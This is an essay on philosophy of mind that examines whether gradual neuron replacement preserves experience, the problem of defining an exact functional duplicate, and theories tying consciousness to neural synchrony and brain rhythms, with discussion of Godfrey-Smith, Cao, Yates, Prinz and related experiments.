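Every brain passes when the surgeons compare it with its neighbour, but the first and last differ by 4 milliseconds. Identity is transitive, which means that if A is identical to B and B is identical to C, then A is identical to C. Having exactly the same organisation is also transitive, but being close enough is not. The brain with five replacements is close enough to the original, and the brain with ten is close enough to the one with five, but the brain with ten is 2 milliseconds slower than the original, which is not close enough. So "close enough" cannot mean "identical in organisation" unless the tolerance is zero.

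The surgeons could get a transitive relation by sorting brains into classes, with delays below 1 millisecond in one class, delays from 1 to just under 2 milliseconds in the next, and so on. But then the brains with four and five replacements would be in different classes even though their delays differ by only 0.2 milliseconds, while the original brain and the one with four replacements would share a class even though their delays differ by 0.8. The boundaries would be as arbitrary as those of the automaton's time steps.

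The surgeons could also compare every brain with the original and require better parts. With a limit of 0.05 milliseconds per replacement, even the twentieth brain would pass.

Godfrey-Smith says that small differences will accumulate as the replacements go on, but how fast they accumulate varies. Delays add up in full only when they are all in the same direction and on the same path. If each of 20 units on a path were early or late at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the total would be 0.2 × √20, or about 0.9 milliseconds.

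### What this does to neuron replacement

The replacement arguments depend on every patient in the series having the original organisation, which Godfrey-Smith denies. He argues that the new units will not do exactly what the old cells did, so the brain's timing and the consistency with which it repeats its activity will change: "First a little, then a lot." Because brains change over time anyway, he compares two histories of the same patient, one with the surgery and one without. He concludes that there is no reason to believe experience would be unaffected, and that it might fade or change in other ways.

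Godfrey-Smith more or less agrees with Block that the replacement arguments beg the question. But Block grants the exact match for the sake of argument, and Godfrey-Smith thinks this concession already puts a lot of pressure on anyone who believes biology matters. He regards his own objection as more basic because it denies that the match is exact.

He makes the same objection to the case in which a switch alternates between a neural circuit and a silicon one. He says the differences will be visible from outside, whatever the patient notices. If the silicon circuit took 2 milliseconds longer, for instance, someone with a good timer could tell which circuit was in use.

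However, the fading argument doesn't need a perfect match. Small delays need not change judgements, so Joe, the half-replaced patient, could respond 4 milliseconds later than Dave and still make the same ones. If Joe's experience had faded, he would be wrong about nearly all of it, which is hardly easier to believe of him than of an exact isomorph. To answer this version of the argument, Godfrey-Smith would have to show that the accumulated differences alter Joe's judgements, or that experience is more sensitive to them than judgement is. Chalmers replied at the talk that a close approximation is good enough because brains are themselves noisy.

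Godfrey-Smith concludes only that nobody has to accept that material is irrelevant. He allows that a computer of present-day design might reproduce everything important, though he doubts this because of a separate theory about brain rhythms. In his 2025 reply to Chalmers, he gives a 10 per cent probability to the view that simulation can produce roughly humanlike experience.

### Using the same grain for minds and brains

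In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) had already used the idea of grain against Putnam's claim that very different brains share mental states. They point out that neuroscientists routinely identify the same brain areas in different species. Korbinian Brodmann's early twentieth-century map of the cerebral cortex, which is still in use, drew on 55 species.

Bechtel and Mundale argue that philosophers made multiple realizability look obvious by describing minds coarsely and brains finely. Described coarsely, a hungry human and a hungry octopus are in the same mental state, but their brains are in the same state too, since neuroscientists can classify the activity together. Their brains differ when described in finer detail, but so do their hungers, because the two animals look for different foods in different ways. Bechtel and Mundale add that asking whether two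 things are the same makes little sense without saying in what respect, and that the right level of detail depends on the reason for comparing them.

Their rule challenges the claim that a copy's brain is a millisecond slow but its experience is exactly the same. Someone who makes this claim may be measuring the brains in milliseconds but describing the experiences in everyday terms, such as "seeing red". If the experiences were described as finely as the brains, they might differ too. But the rule does not show that experiences can differ on the scale of a millisecond, so a finer description might reveal no difference.

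Weiskopf, in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, replies that there are often good reasons to mix grains. Horseshoe crabs and mammals both see Mach bands, illusory light and dark stripes where a gradual change in brightness begins or ends. The standard explanation is lateral inhibition, in which strongly stimulated light receptors dampen the signals of their neighbours. The crab's eye does this with a tangle of nerve fibres and the mammal's with orderly layers of many cell types, and the two use different chemical signals. Biologists have independent reasons for calling these different mechanisms, but explaining why both animals see the stripes requires only what the mechanisms share. The finer details become relevant for explaining the precise form of the stripes.

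Weiskopf also describes a real neuron replacement. In 2000, Szücs and colleagues removed the small circuit that sets one of a lobster's digestive rhythms and replaced one of its living cells with an electronic neuron. They could get the hybrid circuit to produce the same overall pattern of bursts. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated millions of versions of this circuit with different connections. About a fifth produced a broadly similar rhythm, and 452,516 also met narrower criteria based on recordings from real lobsters.

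The lobster results fit Godfrey-Smith's view that similarity comes in degrees, since the number of matching circuits depended on how strict the criteria were. They also show that different mechanisms can meet a given standard. They don't show that an artificial unit could meet every standard at once, or that a standard suitable for digestion would also suit experience.

### Cao's case that function limits the choice of material

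Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, considers Putnam's multiple realizability much less plausible than it once seemed, given what neuroscientists have since learned about brains. She argues that a function limits which materials can perform it. For example, the brain's pinkish-grey colour plays no part in how it works, but probably no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green duplicate.

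A neuron's replacement would have to do more than fire at the right times. Nitric oxide passes through cell membranes and acts on structures inside other cells, so a unit that handled only spikes and synapses would miss this signal. Neurons also respond to changes in blood flow and to chemicals in the blood. Glial cells called astrocytes regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some startle responses. Studies of rat brain slices suggest that glutamate from glial cells can synchronise neurons. If so, replacing glia could change the timing of neurons that the surgeons had not replaced. Chalmers answers that if glia matter, they are part of the functional organisation, and the surgeons must replace them too.

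When a neuron responds to an input, it may also change in ways that alter its next response, so Cao counts these internal changes as part of its output. She allows that one might ignore them when duplicating what a brain does over a few hundred milliseconds, although they may matter even then for adaptation and stability.

Cao's last consideration is speed. A movement at the wrong time can be a different action, and many mental states can function only if they keep pace with other processes or with events in the world. A computer could in theory simulate the chemistry, but simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Cao suggests that some simulations may therefore be physically impossible in the time and space available.

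Cao's examples make a strong case against a unit that copies only spikes. They are weaker evidence that only a neuron could do the whole job, because an artificial unit might, for instance, release nitric oxide. It is also uncertain how many of these details a copy needs. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares living systems to a tornado that keeps its spiral shape while the air in it constantly changes. On this view, the patterns that matter for function may be visible only at an intermediate level of detail. Cao doubts whether the brain has patterns at that level that other materials could share. She describes the brain as a "causal thicket", the philosopher William Wimsatt's term for systems in which levels do not separate cleanly. She is more hopeful about artificial versions of very specific abilities under restricted conditions.

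Cao leaves consciousness aside and says that her argument is compatible with organisational invariance. Pelczar explains in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that Cao's position also differs from Block's. Block thinks biology may contribute something to consciousness beyond its functions, whereas Cao thinks biology matters because other materials cannot perform those functions.

### Undefined, impossible or unnecessary

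People who doubt that anyone will make an exact duplicate of a brain may have any of three claims in mind.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplication is undefined | The absence of any special grain for describing what a brain does | A grain that the brain's own workings single out |
| Exact duplication is defined but physically impossible | Functions that no other material can perform, or perform fast enough | An artificial unit that matches a neuron in every specified respect |
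| Exact duplication is possible but unnecessary | Evidence that the same experience survives small functional differences | A small functional difference that greatly changes experience |

No two of these claims can be true together. If "exact duplicate" has no definite meaning, nobody can show that the laws of nature forbid one, or that surgeons could make one but don't need to. The facts about nitric oxide are therefore no evidence that exact duplication is undefined. Likewise, discovering that experience tolerates delays would not show that an exact copy is possible.

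Godfrey-Smith says that the idea of a perfect duplicate makes no sense, but he also predicts that replacements in different hardware would alter the brain's timing. These statements are consistent if the prediction means that a difference will appear at some fine enough level of detail. Someone who wants to build an emulation mainly needs to know whether an inexact copy is enough, and that question stays open whether exact duplication is undefined or merely impossible.

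### Can a defender say what an exact match is?

One reply to Godfrey-Smith's question is that the timing in a perfect duplicate does not differ at all. Two rods can be defined as exactly equal in length even if nobody can cut them that precisely. Likewise, two leaky neurons match exactly if they have the same equation, time constant and threshold. Since organisational invariance is a conditional principle, it could be true even if no artificial brain ever met the condition.

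This reply works for any specified quantity, such as length, but a brain has countless quantities that one could measure. If the duplicate must match the original in all of them, down to the position of every ion, only an atom-for-atom copy will qualify, and the principle will imply nothing about silicon. If only the timing of spikes must match, a silicon brain might qualify, but the defender then has to explain why the organisation includes spike timing but not ion positions. Chalmers would include whatever is needed to determine behavioural dispositions. Godfrey-Smith can answer that similarity of behaviour also comes in degrees.

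A defender might instead specify, in the definition of a duplicate, how closely it must match the original. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* offers one way to do this, which is to define a duplicate relative to a scientific model. A duplicate must have the measurable properties that the model describes, and the same kinds of causal process must produce its behaviour. Take a simple model of a forest fire in which each burning tree ignites its neighbours. A laptop running the model only simulates the fire, but a board of matches that set one another alight duplicates it relative to that model, even though matches are not trees.

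Under a model that recorded spikes to the nearest millisecond, a duplicate brain would be one whose spikes matched the original's to the nearest millisecond. To choose a model, scientists have to find out which causes are relevant to the phenomenon they want to explain. They can test a model of forest fires against real fires. To model conscious experience, they would first need to know which neural details affect it, which is the point in dispute.

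Adding a tolerance to the invariance principle also creates a logical problem. Suppose the principle is that two brains have exactly the same experience if their response times differ by at most 1 millisecond and they are otherwise alike. Then the original patient has the same experience as the patient with one replacement, who has the same experience as the patient with two, and so on to the twentieth. After 5,000 such replacements, the delay would be one second, and the principle would still imply that the patient's experience had not changed. Any tolerance above zero leads to this result if the chain is long enough.

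This is a version of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Mogensen notes that Chalmers denies his fading argument works this way, and Chalmers does seem to allow that a small change could end an already very faint experience.

A defender can avoid the problem by making only the weaker claim that systems with similar organisations have correspondingly similar mental properties, which is how Pelczar defines mainstream functionalism. Similarity is not transitive, so many small changes can add up to a large one. On this version, a patient who responds 4 milliseconds late probably has almost the same experience as before. Godfrey-Smith's remark about the extra millisecond fits this view, since he also pairs a tiny difference in the process with a tiny difference in experience.

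The difficulty is in saying which organisations are similar. Suppose that in one copy of a brain everything happens 4 milliseconds late, so spikes that arrived together before still do. In another copy, only one input is late, by 3 milliseconds, and the leaky neuron that receives it reaches only 1.74a and fails to fire. The second copy has the smaller delay, but its pattern of activity has changed more. We cannot get a limit in milliseconds from the graded principle without a measure of functional similarity that also tracks similarity of experience.

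### Experience in other materials

Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, agree with Godfrey-Smith, Cao and Block that a silicon chip probably could not replace a neuron while preserving everything relevant to behaviour. One of their reasons is that small differences in timing can have large effects later. But they think this shows only that humans are hard to copy, and that creatures unlike humans might still have experiences even if they were made of other materials.

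They assume that only one galaxy in a billion ever produces a technological civilisation, which still gives a thousand civilisations among the trillion or so observable galaxies. The median estimate in a survey of the scientific literature was more than one civilisation per galaxy. Species that build such civilisations would have to pursue complex goals, communicate and cooperate. These species probably do not all have the same chemistry as humans, since life could use other amino acids, and life in sulphuric acid might make wide use of silicon in its carbon-based molecules.

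The final premise is a Copernican principle that, without evidence to the contrary, we should not assume humans are privileged among behaviourally sophisticated species. If only 2 per cent of these species were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them. Pober and Schwitzgebel suppose that at least 20 per cent, or 200 species, are conscious, and they find it implausible that all 200 would share our chemistry.

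Nobody has observed any of these species, so the conclusion depends heavily on the Copernican principle, which its proponents describe as a default that evidence could overturn. Good evidence that experience depends on a particular biological process would be a reason to reject the principle. Without such evidence, the argument makes it hard to move from "silicon cannot copy a neuron exactly" to "only neurons can support experience".

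This view offers less reassurance to a person who hopes to survive as an emulation. Pober and Schwitzgebel point out that the more finely one specifies a property, the fewer materials can have it. A corkscrew can be made from many materials, but a moulded plastic corkscrew of one exact shape can be made from far fewer. "Having the experience this person would have had" is a much finer specification than "having some experience". They grant that even humanlike consciousness may require fine biological detail, so an emulation with altered timing might be conscious without having the experiences of the person it copies.

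Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether present-day computer chips could support any experience. Pober would assume they cannot until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Schwitzgebel would leave the question open, provided chips can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.

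## The view that synchrony and rhythm are part of the basis of experience

Godfrey-Smith doubts that a present-day computer could reproduce everything important about a brain, because he thinks electrical rhythms spread across the brain help to produce experience. Neuroscientists had linked rhythm to consciousness decades earlier, while trying to explain how the brain combines separate features into one perceived object. If they were right, an emulation that preserved every connection and every neuron's firing rate might still lack some or all of the original's experience because its neurons no longer fired together.

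### The binding problem

Different areas of the visual cortex specialise in different features. In monkeys, neurons in area MT respond mostly to motion and depth, and those in area V4 to colour and shape. Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, point out that nobody has found a single area whose neurons correspond to everything we see. Yet someone who watches a red ball roll past a green box sees the redness, roundness and movement as belonging to the ball. The binding problem is the question of how neurons that respond to different features of one object come to act as a unit.

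The brain could have a separate neuron for each combination of features, but the number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. The neuroscientist Wolf Singer describes how such neurons could arise if several feature detectors send signals to one higher cell, with a threshold high enough that it responds only when they are all active. With ten colours, ten shapes, ten directions of motion and a hundred positions, describing any object would take 130 kinds of feature detector, or 100,000 kinds of cell if each combination had its own. Crick and Koch accept that there may be specialised cells for important objects such as faces, but not for everything a person could see.

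Crick and Koch adopted a different solution, proposed by the theorist Christoph von der Malsburg, in which neurons that respond to the same object fire at about the same time. They suggested that attention selects an object and makes the relevant neurons fire in step, probably at 40 to 70 cycles a second (in the gamma range). In their account, this firing activates working memory, which holds a few items for some seconds, and the person becomes aware of the object. Revonsuo and Newman (1999), in *Binding and Consciousness*, credit Crick and Koch with the first explicit connection between binding and a theory of consciousness.

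Their evidence included recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Two neurons 7 millimetres apart fired in closely matched rhythms, at about 50 cycles a second, when both responded to a single moving bar. The match was weaker when two shorter, separate moving bars stimulated them. Most of the cats were lightly anaesthetised, so nobody knows what they saw. Researchers also recorded similar rhythms in alert cats.

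On this theory, a copy without synchrony would still register red, round and moving, but it would not join these features into a ball, at least when the combination was unfamiliar. Crick and Koch also tentatively proposed a very brief "fleeting awareness" of features that does not depend on this kind of binding, and the copy might keep this awareness.

### What synchrony does to the receiving cell

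Crick and Koch expected synchronous spikes to have a larger effect because they arrive at the next neuron together. The leaky neuron with a time constant of 10 milliseconds shows how large the difference can be. Ten cells send signals to it, each firing 40 times a second, and every spike raises its voltage by an amount a. If the ten fire together, each volley raises the voltage by 10a. If they fire in turn, with a spike arriving every 2.5 milliseconds, the voltage never rises above

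a/(1 − e<sup>−2.5/10</sup>) ≈ 4.5a.

With a threshold of 8a, the receiving cell fires in the first case and stays silent in the second, although the connections and the ten firing rates are the same. A copy that lost synchrony would therefore tend to lose some of its firing rates too. To preserve every rate, its builders would have to make the silent cells fire by some other means.

Synchrony may also control which signals get through. Yates (2018), in *Neural Synchrony and the Causal Efficacy of Consciousness*, explains communication through coherence, a hypothesis that the neuroscientist Pascal Fries proposed in 2005. A group of neurons with a gamma rhythm is easier to excite at some points in each cycle than at others. One group might represent an apple and another a pear, both sending signals to the same higher area. If only the apple group is in step with that area, its spikes arrive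 when the area is receptive, while the pear group's spikes arrive when the area is inhibited. Signals need to arrive at the right point in the higher area's cycle, which depends on the distance they travel, so the groups sending them need not fire at the same instant as that area.

At 40 cycles a second, a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so a delay of one millisecond shifts a spike by 4 per cent of a cycle. A delay that all the neurons share leaves them in step, though it can slow a rhythm that depends on signals going round a loop. Jitter gradually destroys the synchrony. If each spike is early or late by a random amount with a standard deviation σ, in seconds, one common measure of its alignment with a rhythm of frequency f is

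R = e<sup>−(2πfσ)²/2</sup>,

where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none.

| Standard deviation of the jitter | Alignment with a 40 Hz gamma rhythm | Alignment with a 25 Hz beta rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2 ms | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 5 ms | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 10 ms | 0.04 | 0.29 |

According to *A moment to reflect upon perceptual synchrony*, neurons that respond to grouped features can align their spikes to within a few milliseconds. An extra millisecond of jitter would hardly disturb a gamma rhythm, while ten milliseconds would almost abolish it. Theories based on synchrony therefore imply a rough size at which timing errors begin to matter, but no sharp limit.

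### Perception with and without synchrony

Researchers test whether synchrony accompanies experience by looking for cases in which the stimulus stays the same but the experience changes. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different image, and the person sees first one and then the other. Yates describes a 1999 experiment in which one eye viewed a red vertical grating and the other a blue horizontal one. The gratings flickered at different rates, between 7 and 12 times a second, so the researchers could identify the brain's response to each by its frequency. When people reported seeing a grating, activity at its flicker rate became more synchronous, both within the visual cortex and between distant areas.

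A 1997 study of cats is closer to the imagined copy. The cats had a squint, which makes one eye dominate when the two see different pictures. Neurons that represented the dominant eye's picture became more synchronous in the gamma range, and those that represented the other eye's picture became less so. The neurons were in early visual areas, and their firing rates showed no relation to which picture was dominant. The cats could not report what they saw, and the researchers assumed they saw the dominant eye's picture.

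In a third study, from 2007, a word appeared for 33 milliseconds between two masking images. Gamma activity rose locally whether or not people saw the word, and even unseen words affected later responses to related meanings. But activity in widely separated areas of the brain briefly synchronized only when people reported seeing the word.

Valdas Noreika, a neuroscientist who commented on Singer's work, considers gamma synchrony across the brain perhaps the most studied candidate for the neural correlate of consciousness, the brain activity that goes with experience. Gamma synchrony is not sufficient for experience, because neurons are also highly synchronous in epileptic seizures. One study even found that long-distance gamma synchrony increased under general anaesthesia. Engel and colleagues, in *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (1999), suggest only that synchrony may be one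 of several necessary conditions.

### Prinz on attention and gamma rhythms

The philosopher Jesse Prinz develops a more detailed theory in *The Conscious Brain* (2012). He argues that we are conscious of representations at an intermediate level of perception, such as surfaces and shapes seen from a particular point of view. These are less elementary than isolated edges but more detailed than abstract categories. They become conscious when attention makes them available to working memory. Prinz says this happens in the brain when and only when the representations are carried by "vectorwaves" in the gamma range, which are rhythmic patterns of activity across groups of neurons. He also connects synchrony with the unity and duration of experience.

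Prinz's theory implies that a person whose neurons kept their firing rates but lost their gamma rhythms would lose consciousness. Its implications for a silicon copy are less clear. The philosopher Christopher Mole, in his review of *The Conscious Brain*, points out that Prinz does not consider the link between consciousness and gamma rhythms necessary in every possible case, or even a law of nature. Mole compares it to duct tape that holds a piece of furniture together. That piece would collapse without the tape, but other furniture stands without any. Gamma rhythms might likewise explain how human brains produce experience without being the only way to produce it.

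Prinz doubts that very different physical systems can have the same conscious states, and some of his remarks suggest that gamma rhythms are essential to consciousness. Mole thinks these remarks go further than Prinz's theory requires.

### Yates on synchrony in other materials

Yates thinks synchrony might be part of what experience is, and that silicon could have it too. He starts from an old problem about how experience can cause behaviour. If pain is a particular state of human neurons, it can make people wince, but only creatures with brains like ours can feel it. If pain is a functional role, other creatures can feel it too, but the physical state that fills the role seems to cause the wincing by itself. Yates therefore looks for a property that different materials can share and that has effects of its own.

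Yates bases his argument on the shape of a water molecule. The bonds to the two hydrogen atoms form an angle of about 104.5 degrees, so their electrical pulls do not cancel out, which explains why water molecules line up in an electric field. Three plastic balls can have the same arrangement. Yates argues that because the explanation is impossible without the angle, the angle has a causal role that it does not inherit from the individual atoms. He treats the phase difference between two rhythms as the angle's counterpart in time, and says it has the same kind of causal role because it explains why signals from one group of neurons get through and signals from another do not.

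He then proposes that a content is conscious when perceptual systems and enough higher cognitive systems represent it through oscillations in electrical potential, and connections between these systems synchronise them. Two people's brains that happened to oscillate in step would therefore not share an experience. On this account, seizures and anaesthesia are not counterexamples, because synchrony matters only when it joins the systems that represent the content.

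A silicon network could meet both conditions, but a copy that lost synchrony would not, even if it kept the causal pattern described by psychology. A crowd of people passing signals to one another would not meet them either, whereas Chalmers would count the crowd as conscious if it had the brain's organisation at a fine enough grain.

Yates argues that the material itself does not matter because neurons pass on only electrical changes, and the receiving cell is not affected by how those changes came about. But nitric oxide and the other chemical signals that Cao describes also pass between neurons, so Yates needs a further reason for thinking that only the electrical changes matter. He presents his theory as a sketch, probably too simple to be correct, to show that this kind of view is possible.

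Chalmers's fading argument challenges Yates and Prinz if builders force every neuron in the unsynchronised copy to fire at its old rate. Muscles respond largely to how often their nerves fire, so the copy would probably talk and act much as before. It would say that it saw a red ball, although on both theories it would see nothing. But the argument assumes that the copy's judgements have the same organisation as the original's. If synchrony normally carries perceptual information to the areas that make judgements, and the builders have replaced it with outside control of each cell, the organisation has changed and the copy's words are poor evidence of what it judges or experiences.

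### Godfrey-Smith on rhythms and the whole of experience

Godfrey-Smith's theory extends beyond gamma rhythms and the binding of features. He distinguishes the signals that pass from cell to cell across synapses from large, diffuse electrical patterns such as brain waves. He conjectures that the combination of these two kinds of activity is central to felt experience, and calls this view the neural dynamics of subjectivity. In his theory, experience also requires a point of view, which animals acquire by sensing, acting and linking the two.

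He connects these patterns with what he calls an experiential profile, the total way things feel to someone at a moment. A person attending mainly to a friend's words may also be aware of an ache, a noise in the street, low spirits and tiredness, which all contribute to a single overall feeling. Large-scale brain activity is similar, since sights, sounds, touch and the state of the body all modify an ongoing pattern.

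Godfrey-Smith thinks this resemblance helps explain why the activity feels like anything. He contrasts it with Block's suggestion that consciousness may depend on the constant alternation between electrical and chemical signals in the brain. The alternation makes sense as a design, because chemical synapses are easy to modify, which helps animals learn, and electrical signals are fast. But Godfrey-Smith does not see how the alternation helps explain experience.

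The resemblance is suggestive but not strong evidence, because many inputs can affect the overall state of any highly connected network, even one without brain waves. Showing that the rhythms matter requires evidence that they do something the network could not do without them.

A copy with the right connections and firing rates but no large-scale rhythms would have only one of the two kinds of activity. On this view, it would lack part of the basis of experience, and its experience might be different or absent. Godfrey-Smith does not commit to a particular frequency. He expects consciousness to come in degrees, so a small loss of synchrony would not necessarily remove it. He also requires the rhythms to be physically present in the machine. Whether a computer's model of a rhythm could be enough is a separate question.

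### Attention in flies

Some of Godfrey-Smith's main evidence comes from fruit flies, whose brains have about 200,000 neurons and no cortex. In 2003, Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved an object through a fly's field of view while recording electrical activity in its brain. They found a beta response that changed with the object's shape and with reward, but not with the contrast in brightness between the object and its background. They also found a slower wave that changed with contrast but not with shape or reward. The beta response fell sharply when the fly was in a sleep-like state, but the slower wave did not.

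The beta response therefore seems to depend on whether the object matters to the fly. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, a review of such findings, reports that the response also grew when the fly learned to associate an object with the smell of banana. According to the review, the fly may have experienced the object, or it may only have been sorting stimuli automatically into good and bad.

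In 2020, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates, both slower than the beta rhythm. The flicker of an attended object shows up in a fly's brain activity, so the researchers could use the rates to tell which object a fly was attending to. Flies normally prefer larger objects, and at first their brain activity matched the larger object's flicker more closely. The researchers then used light to switch on a reward circuit in the flies' brains, so that the flies associated the smaller object with reward. When both objects were in view again, the flies were more likely to attend to the smaller one. Their beta rhythm also became phase-locked to its flicker, meaning that the timing of the two became linked.

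*Balancing Prediction and Surprise*, by Van De Poll and van Swinderen, instead calls the circuit in the same study an arousal system and says that switching it on drew the flies towards novel objects, whatever their innate preferences. General arousal might strengthen the beta rhythm without any change in attention, but it would not by itself explain why the rhythm locked to one object's flicker and not to the other's.

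The researchers changed reward or arousal and observed the rhythm, but they did not change the rhythm to see whether the fly's attention changed, so the experiments do not establish that the rhythm causes attention. The experiments also do not show that flies have experiences, because an animal might be able to select an object without feeling anything. They do show that rhythm and attention can be closely connected without a cortex.

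### A test of sustained synchrony in people

In 2025, a large experiment tested what two rival theories of consciousness predict about synchrony. Integrated information theory holds that experience depends on how strongly the parts of a network influence one another as a whole, and its supporters expect the relevant network to lie mainly at the back of the cortex. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a major role. Dehaene and Changeux (2011), who support this theory, count long-distance beta and gamma synchrony among the signs that information has become conscious.

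*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of predictions that supporters of both theories had agreed on beforehand with neutral researchers, who collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The synchrony tests used magnetic recordings from outside the head and electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy.

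| | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted connection | Between early visual areas and areas that respond to faces or objects | Between areas that respond to faces or objects and the prefrontal cortex |
| Predicted duration | As long as the person sees the picture | Briefly, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after it appears |
| Result of the planned test of phase synchrony | No sustained gamma synchrony | No gamma synchrony specific to faces or objects at the predicted time |

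The researchers did find synchrony between early visual areas and areas that respond to faces or objects, but it was brief and at lower frequencies, from 2 to 25 cycles a second. Most of it came from the areas' immediate responses to the picture. Two areas that each react at a fixed time after a picture appears will look synchronous even if neither influences the other.

An additional analysis measured whether the strength of activity in different areas rose and fell together. It found brief gamma-range links with the prefrontal cortex at about the time workspace theory predicts. This is weaker support for communication through coherence, which depends on the exact phase of the rhythms, because two areas can become more active at the same time while their cycles remain out of step.

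The failure to find sustained synchrony at the back of the brain is a serious problem for integrated information theory, but only 12 of the electrodes inside the brain were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the experiment's larger lesson is how limited the measurements are. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests in monkeys and mice.

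Ferrante and colleagues say that synchrony theories do not share the prediction of sustained synchrony at the back of the brain. Crick and Koch can accept a brief burst, because they think synchrony binds an object's features and activates working memory, which might then hold the object without any rhythm. The result is a bigger problem for Yates, because if synchrony is part of what makes a person conscious of a face, it should last as long as the person sees the face, at least between the perceptual areas and some higher ones. He could reply that the experiment tested only some of those connections. It also did not compare seen and unseen pictures, so it cannot show whether synchrony makes the difference between them.

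### Are the rhythms by-products?

Many neuroscientists think brain rhythms are side effects of more important activity. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, says that on this view the rhythms are like the hum of an old computer. The hum would change when the computer worked harder, but the computation could be copied without it. Cells may oscillate simply because of how they are built, and connected oscillators tend to fall into step, as pendulum clocks on a shared beam do.

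Godfrey-Smith replies that the rhythms affect when neurons spike, and the spikes also affect the rhythms. This distinguishes the rhythms from a hum, but they could still be part of the brain's general maintenance. They might, for example, keep activity from getting out of control without contributing to what anyone thinks or feels.

He also points out that flies, bees and octopuses have similar rhythms, which change with attention, sleep or anaesthesia much as ours do. It would be surprising to find this connection in such different animals if the rhythms were useless, but less surprising if all nervous systems oscillated when active and the rhythm simply varied with the amount or kind of activity. The study of cats counts against the simplest version of this explanation, since synchrony changed in the cats without a corresponding change in firing rates.

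In *The Ongoing Search for the Neuronal Correlate of Consciousness*, Singer acknowledges that most evidence relating neuronal activity to behaviour is correlational, which makes it hard to tell causes from by-products. Experiments that directly alter a neuronal rhythm provide better evidence of its effects.

### Can a neuron carry two signals?

Another objection is specific to binding. In *Synchrony Unbound*, Shadlen and Movshon (1999) point out that if synchrony labels the features of an object, every neuron has to send two signals. One indicates how well the stimulus matches what the neuron responds to, and the other indicates which object the feature belongs to.

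In principle, the number of spikes could carry the first signal and their timing the second. But a neuron that fires 20 times a second produces only about four spikes in 200 milliseconds, which would give other cells little information about which rhythm it belonged to. The brain could partly overcome this by combining spikes from many neurons.

Even if other neurons could read synchrony as a label, part of the binding problem would remain, because something has to determine which neurons should share the label. Crick and Koch recognised this and suggested that the brain uses knowledge stored in its connections to decide which features go together. If so, synchrony might communicate the grouping to other brain areas without producing it.

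*Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) reports a direct test in area MT. Earlier studies had focused on neurons that responded to overlapping or aligned parts of the scene. This study included more varied pairs of neurons and used partly hidden objects, so that features could belong together without being joined in the image. The synchrony of the neurons' spikes depended little on whether the features belonged together.

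This is evidence against synchrony as a general method of binding, although synchrony might still bind features across different brain areas. It is a bigger problem for Crick and Koch than for Yates or Godfrey-Smith, whose theories do not require synchrony to solve the binding problem.

### Why don't flickering lights change experience?

Block raised a different difficulty in conversation with Godfrey-Smith. Electric lights and other devices constantly expose people to flicker at many frequencies, which might affect the brain's rhythms. If those rhythms mattered greatly to experience, one would expect flicker to change experience in obvious ways. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

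One possible answer is that most flicker does not interfere with the relevant rhythms. Many lights on mains electricity flicker 100 or 120 times a second, well above the 40 to 70 that Crick and Koch proposed. A network can also have several rhythms at once. Yates says the flicker rhythms in the rivalry experiment were separate from those the brain used to represent the gratings. *Competing visual flicker reveals attention-like rivalry in the fly brain* found that the fly brain's response to flicker depended on the fly's behavioural state, what it had seen before and how noticeable the stimulus was.

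This answer makes the theory harder to test unless its defenders say which rhythms matter. In the rivalry experiment, flicker drove rhythms across much of the brain, yet people still saw one grating or the other, so a good deal of rhythm can be added without disrupting experience. Block's objection would be much stronger if flicker disrupted the brain's own gamma or beta rhythms and left experience unchanged. Someone building an emulation faces the same uncertainty about which rhythms matter, and copying every rhythm in a brain would include those caused by the lights in the room.

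## The view that the timing of brain events is not the timing of experience

Godfrey-Smith thinks that if a process underlying experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience is slightly different too. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne reject the view of experience this claim relies on. They accept that every brain event happens at a definite time, but argue that these times do not determine the order in which a person experiences things. They also argue that within a few hundred milliseconds there may be no fact about exactly when someone became conscious of something.

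### No finish line in the brain

Light travels faster than sound, but the brain takes longer to process what we see than what we hear. People press a button 30 to 40 milliseconds sooner for a sound than for a flash, which is roughly how long sound takes to travel ten metres. Ernst Pöppel inferred that a simultaneous flash and bang ten metres away become available in the brain at the same time. Dennett and Kinsbourne point out that he could calculate this only because he used the button press as the endpoint.

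Different brain areas register an object's appearance, shape, colour and movement at different times. If signal A reaches one area before signal B, but B reaches another area first, it is unclear which arrival should determine what the person experiences first. The order would be clear if all the signals came together in one place to become conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this picture the Cartesian Theater, after Descartes, who thought the pineal gland was that place. They think many scientists still reason as if such a place existed, though hardly anyone now believes in one.

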